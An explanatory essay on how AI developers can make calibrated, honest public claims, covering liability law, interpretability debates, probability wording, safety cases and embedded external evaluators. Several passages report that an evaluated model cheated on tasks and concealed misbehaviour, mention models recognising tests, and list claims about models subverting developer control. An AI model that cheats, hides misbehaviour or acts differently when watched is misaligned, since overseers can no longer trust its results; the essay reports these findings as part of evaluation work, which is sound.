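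California enacted SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. Legislators had by then removed the older bill's most controversial part, which held companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* explains. (Ball told the newsletter that he was roughly 75% confident the bill would become law by the end of September. Newsom signed it on the 29th, so that forecast has a Brier score of about 0.06.)

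SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

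This exemption is close to a legal test of calibration, because a developer can be wrong without breaking the law if it had reasonable grounds for what it said. But the law is narrow. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law would not cover a false claim about how often a model invents court cases.

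Securities law covers a wider range of subjects, if they matter to investors. Companies often try to protect themselves by writing "we believe", which turns a statement of fact into an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. So a company that wrote "we believe our models are safe" without having tested them could be liable even if its executives believed it. A US statute also protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings such as Anthropic's.

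The SEC has already punished some simple overclaims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. Those cases were easy because the companies had described abilities they didn't have. It would be much harder to prove that a company had overstated how well it understood a real model.

State consumer protection laws cover what companies tell customers. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading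 age-specific protections". The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

Cases like these could make it risky for a company to overclaim to the public and underclaim in court. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe and later tells a judge that nobody could have predicted what the chatbot would say, the judge may ask how the company knew the chatbot was safe.

Most lawsuits are over statements that were too reassuring, because the people who sue have usually lost something by relying on them. Investors seldom sue a company for exaggerating its risks, although SB 53's wording is broad enough to cover misleadingly alarming statements too. Lawyers therefore tend to push developers towards underclaims or silence. Even if all these laws had existed in 2023, none would clearly have applied to the "resolved" claim. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't develop advanced models, and it was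 addressing politicians rather than customers or buyers of its shares.

### Whether rules should depend on internals at all

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, argues that governments should not require an AI system's internal workings to be explained before allowing it into medicine, lending or criminal justice. It separates the question of how a system works from whether somebody should be allowed to use it for a particular job. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of what happens in a surgeon's brain, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, lawsuits and the power to take away a licence.

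The proposal would authorise each use of a model separately, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In one experiment, consultants with AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to get a particular management problem right than consultants without it. An authority would check each use for six things: a defined area of use, outputs that somebody can check, monitoring after release, a named person or company responsible, a way for those affected to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each scores 1 if present and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

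VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A legal model with excellent test results and careful monitoring would therefore score 0 if clients had no way to challenge its advice. An average would have given it 0.83 and hidden the problem. Passing only makes the use eligible for approval, and an institution still has to decide whether to approve it.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt that knowledge of a model's internals would be enough. One clinical study found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internals and how well the model's output dealt with it. The internals contained the relevant information, but detecting it didn't correct the output.

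AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and doubts that full explanations are possible. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to use would be about a paragraph long. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The article recommends studying broad patterns of activity instead, as meteorologists study weather fronts rather than molecules. This part of the argument has held up better than the claim that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent", which the article made more than a year before the Jacobian lens came out.

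In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists says it wants the US government to fund interpretability, arrange joint research with companies, and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes work. Purchasing officials would count a lack of understanding against a system. The federation argues that officials will not adopt systems they find unpredictable, so better understanding would lead to more use. But officials would need a ranking of how interpretable different systems are, and the federation concedes that defining one is currently challenging. Until researchers agree on what to measure, a supplier could quote whichever percentage made its system look best.

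Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) treats knowledge of a model's internals as useful but incomplete evidence. It describes a feature that researchers had labelled "word starts with the letter S". The feature responded to "stream", "send" and "store", but very often failed to respond to "short". A regulator who relied on the label would usually be right but would have no warning of the exceptions. The guide proposes that developers report this knowledge in a standard format, and suggests tax credits or purchasing preferences for models that developers can show they understand.

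For most uses, *The Open-Box Fallacy* seems to have the better argument. If a model reads X-rays, a hospital can compare its answers with what later happened to the patients, as medicine has long done, and an explanation of its neurons would add little. But the institutions that the paper relies on do less in practice than they are supposed to. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of the documents for AI medical devices approved by US regulators included plans for a study after release. Its comparison with surgeons is also imperfect, because a bad surgeon harms one hospital's patients, while thousands of hospitals may be running the same faulty model.

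Checking outputs works least well when a model can detect that it is being checked. The paper acknowledges this problem, and monitoring after release solves it only if the first serious failure is small enough to learn from. For a model that might help make a weapon or escape its developer's control, regulators have good reason to ask for evidence from the model's internals as well. They can't yet require a complete explanation of the model before release, because no developer could provide one and the rule would amount to a ban.

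## Writing a claim that matches the evidence

Regulators can't demand a complete explanation of a model, so, like customers and reporters, they depend on what its developer chooses to state. Suppose the company behind the imaginary legal model wants to announce, "Our model no longer invents court cases." Lawyers have checked every citation in 2,000 of its answers and found 4 invented cases. The announcement would be false, but the result is good, and customers would want to know about it.

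### Six steps from evidence to claim

1. Name the model and the conditions. The lawyers tested version 2.1 with its search tool switched on, so the claim can't cover the model without search.
2. State the object and the grade of understanding. The test describes a failure mode. The company can't yet explain the four inventions, and should admit it.
3. Give the evidence and its coverage. The company drew the questions at random from what customers asked about American contract law in October, so it has learned nothing about patents.
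4. Attach a level of confidence. With 4 failures in 2,000, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%.
5. Say what would show the claim wrong. If the true rate is 0.2%, more than 10 inventions in the next 2,000 answers would occur by chance only about once in 350 such tests.
6. Set a date for review, because a new version or a new kind of customer can make the figure obsolete.

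The claim then comes out like this:

> In November 2026, version 2.1 of our legal model, with search switched on, invented a court case in 4 of 2,000 answers. We chose the questions at random from those that customers asked about American contract law in October. The true rate for such questions is probably between 0.05% and 0.5%. We have not tested other areas of law, and we don't know why the model invented these cases. If it invents a case in more than 10 of our next 2,000 answers, this estimate is probably too low. We will repeat the test in February 2027.

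The full claim is too long for an advertisement. A shorter version could read, "In our November test, version 2.1 invented a case in 4 of 2,000 answers about American contract law," and link to the rest. This keeps the version, date, scope and both numbers, which readers can't work out for themselves.

People find the fifth step hardest. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches obvious misbehaviour might also catch worse kinds. It added that it could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Both inferences are reasonable, but together they make it hard to say which test result would count against the claim that OpenAI can catch dangerous misalignment.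 One way to test the claim is to plant misbehaviour in a copy of the model and count how often the monitors detect it.

### Words for probability

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He later asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

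The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has since given such words fixed ranges. The US intelligence community has set its own ranges in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
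| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC also allows "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Its ranges are nested, so an event with a 97% chance is likely, very likely and extremely likely, whereas the intelligence ranges lie end to end. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist, so a developer that uses either scale has to say which one.

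Both institutions separate likelihood from confidence, which is a judgement about how good the grounds for a claim are. Anyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A developer that gives its next model a 50% chance of beating the current one at tax law may have almost no grounds for the number. The IPCC grades confidence in five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree about it, and it attaches no percentages to these levels. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

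Writers can make a probability word clearer by putting its numerical range beside it, as in "very likely (over 90%)", which adds only two words. Defining the word in an appendix doesn't help much. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the range beside the word brought the answers closer to the official meaning.

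Companies may worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They gave people facts on subjects such as unemployment and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. A vague statement such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure" is therefore probably the worst way to disclose uncertainty. The experiments dealt mainly with official-sounding statistics, though, and readers may treat a company's figures about its own product differently.

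The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives neither a likelihood nor a confidence level for its warning about the "evaluation gap", so readers can't tell whether pre-release tests mislead people one time in ten or one time in two. A percentage would be hard to justify because nobody has counted how often this happens. A confidence level would be easier because the IPCC's method requires only a judgement about the evidence and how far experts agree, and the report could draw on more than 100 experts.

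### Structured arguments

Good wording doesn't prove that a claim is true, so outsiders need ways to check it. One is to ask for the whole argument. Operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants write safety cases, in which a main claim rests on smaller claims and each of those rests on evidence. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, is using a similar structure to examine OpenAI's models. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement and which run roughly as follows:

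1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody could detect it.

Setting the claims out like this shows which ones depend on others. The third claim, a clean record of internal use, means little if models can plan without leaving readable reasoning, so it depends on the fourth. The second claim is weaker if models recognise the tests.

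The structure also affects how sure anyone should be of the conclusion. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. If the conclusion needs all four, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any one is enough, the chance that all four are false is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Apollo's claims fit neither pattern exactly, and they aren't independent. But a developer that writes "four lines of evidence support our conclusion" ought to say which pattern its evidence is closer to.

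A safety case can be well organized and still be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that its authors had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for thirty years. Outsiders can find weak steps in a written argument, but they can't tell from the document whether the evidence is accurate or whether its authors left out a danger.

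Outside reviewers do find weak steps in developers' arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which is different from finding the conclusion false. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Quoting only the agreement misrepresents the review.

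### Sealed predictions

Publishing predictions is an easier way to check a claim. Developers who worry that a forecast would reveal their plans to competitors can use a hash function, which turns a document into a short string of characters. They publish the string before a release and the document a year later. Changing even a comma in the document gives a completely different string, so anyone can recompute the string to confirm that nobody has edited the forecasts.

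A sealed document needs to include some random characters, or a competitor could guess likely forecasts and hash each one until it found a match. The developer also has to disclose how many sealed documents exist. Otherwise it could seal twenty contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true.

A good forecasting record is evidence that the developer can predict what it chose to forecast. It doesn't show that the developer can explain those outcomes, and the results come too late to help anyone deciding whether to use the model now.

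### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The testers also had few rights. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions, but it still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

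Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz.

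| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls into them. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
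| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected alignment tests | One report, on released models only. OpenAI may request redactions. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed access.

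The best argument for access like this is that an evaluator can compare what a company believes in private with what it tells the public. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the factor could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one private indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was arguably true but badly calibrated, because it suggested the factor was comfortably below the threshold of two.

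Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A journalist can accurately write that METR reached this estimate after seeing private data, but can't check how METR got from the data to the number.

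The OpenAI pilots are narrower than the company led people to expect. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

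These terms limit what each report can support. Transluce may be able to vouch for the quality of the alignment tests it reviews, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will learn nothing from it about those models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. So a passage that doesn't mention employees' worries is weak evidence that they had none, and readers should look for the list of refusals.

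Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but a report should then make clear whether it describes the model before or after the fix.

Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Yet Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's findings may be sound, but it should state in its reports who paid for the work.

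### Three more rewrites

The claim about invented court cases concerned failures. Claims about internals and capabilities need different repairs.

Casado's statement that the black-box problem was "solved" dates from December 2023. Two months earlier, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split 512 neurons of a tiny, one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. Casado could have said:

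In October, researchers found thousands of features in a very small language model, and people could interpret most of them. Nobody has published a similar result for a leading commercial model. Open models let more researchers attempt this kind of work.

The rewrite replaces "solved" with an actual result, and it gives the model's size because that was the main reason for doubt. It still supports Casado's defence of open models.

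A campaigner might make the opposite mistake and write, "Nobody has any idea what goes on inside these models." A better version would be:

> As of December 2026, nobody can explain most of a leading model's answers from its internals. Researchers can detect some concepts and trace some answers, but they cannot show by looking inside that a model has no hidden aim.

The revision omits "any idea" because one traced answer disproves it. The second sentence describes what researchers can do and then the gap that matters most for safety.

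For capabilities, take the headline "GPT-5.6 Sol can do 270 hours of work on its own." METR did get a time horizon of more than 270 hours, but only by counting the model's cheating as success. When it counted cheating as failure, its usual method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the cheating attempts altogether gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. A fair summary would be:

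> In June 2026, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure. The estimate rises to more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

The summary replaces "can do" with "completes roughly half the time", because that is how a time horizon is defined, and "work" with "software tasks". It gives both numbers because how cheating is counted changes the result more than twentyfold. Quoting either number alone, even the cautious-looking 11 hours, would hide this. A longer summary should also include METR's judgment, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the best models of its time.

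### Signs of a badly calibrated claim

Some true claims have these faults, so finding one is a reason to ask for more rather than to assume the claim is false.

- "Understand" appears without an object or a grade, so the speaker can later pick whichever meaning turned out to be right.
- A percentage has no denominator. "We can interpret 90%" might refer to neurons, features or answers.
- "We found no evidence of deception" comes without a description of the search or how often it finds deception that somebody has planted.
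- "Our models" covers a whole product line when the company tested one version.
- The number falls just on the convenient side of a threshold, and the sentence gives only the side.
- "Audited" or "verified" describes a much looser arrangement. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* asks people not to say that METR audited GPT-4 or Claude, because that early work was informal and METR had no right to disclose its findings.
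- The speaker can't name any result that would change the claim.

### Correcting a claim in public

Suppose that in January the legal company finds a mistake in its test. Its lawyers had accepted answers that attached invented rulings to the names of real cases. When they recheck the 2,000 answers, the count rises from 4 to 32. The company could publish this:

> Correction, 20 January 2027. On 8 December we wrote that version 2.1 invented a court case in 4 of 2,000 answers. The correct figure is 32, or 1.6%. Our checkers had missed answers that gave an invented ruling under the name of a real case. The same mistake affects all the rates we have published since June, and we are recalculating them. We have written to every customer who received the old figure.

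The correction repeats the old number so that anyone who has it in their notes will recognise it. Giving the cause lets readers work out what else may be wrong. The company should leave the original statement online with a link to the correction, because deleting it would make it hard for people to see what they had relied on.

If version 2.2 instead invented more cases, the December statement would still be right about version 2.1. The company would need a new dated claim, and calling it a correction would make the company's record look worse than it was. A company would be more tempted to misleadingly call a mistake an "update".

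The IPCC has an official vocabulary for expressing likelihood, but its 2007 report still relied on a bad source. The report called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high", based on a campaign group's report that relied on a magazine article. When the IPCC corrected the claim in January 2010, it expressed regret, acknowledged that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence, and explained that its broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers still held.

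A routine process for publishing bad news helps, because a company that decides case by case will find reasons to wait. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders can't tell how many cases OpenAI left out. When METR revised its May review of Anthropic's argument, it published the original and updated versions together, with an appendix listing the differences.

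A correction also has to reach the people who received the original claim. Carmack admitted on social media that the "resolved" statement was wrong, but the statement remained in a parliamentary committee's published evidence. A short letter to the committee's clerk would have been more useful.
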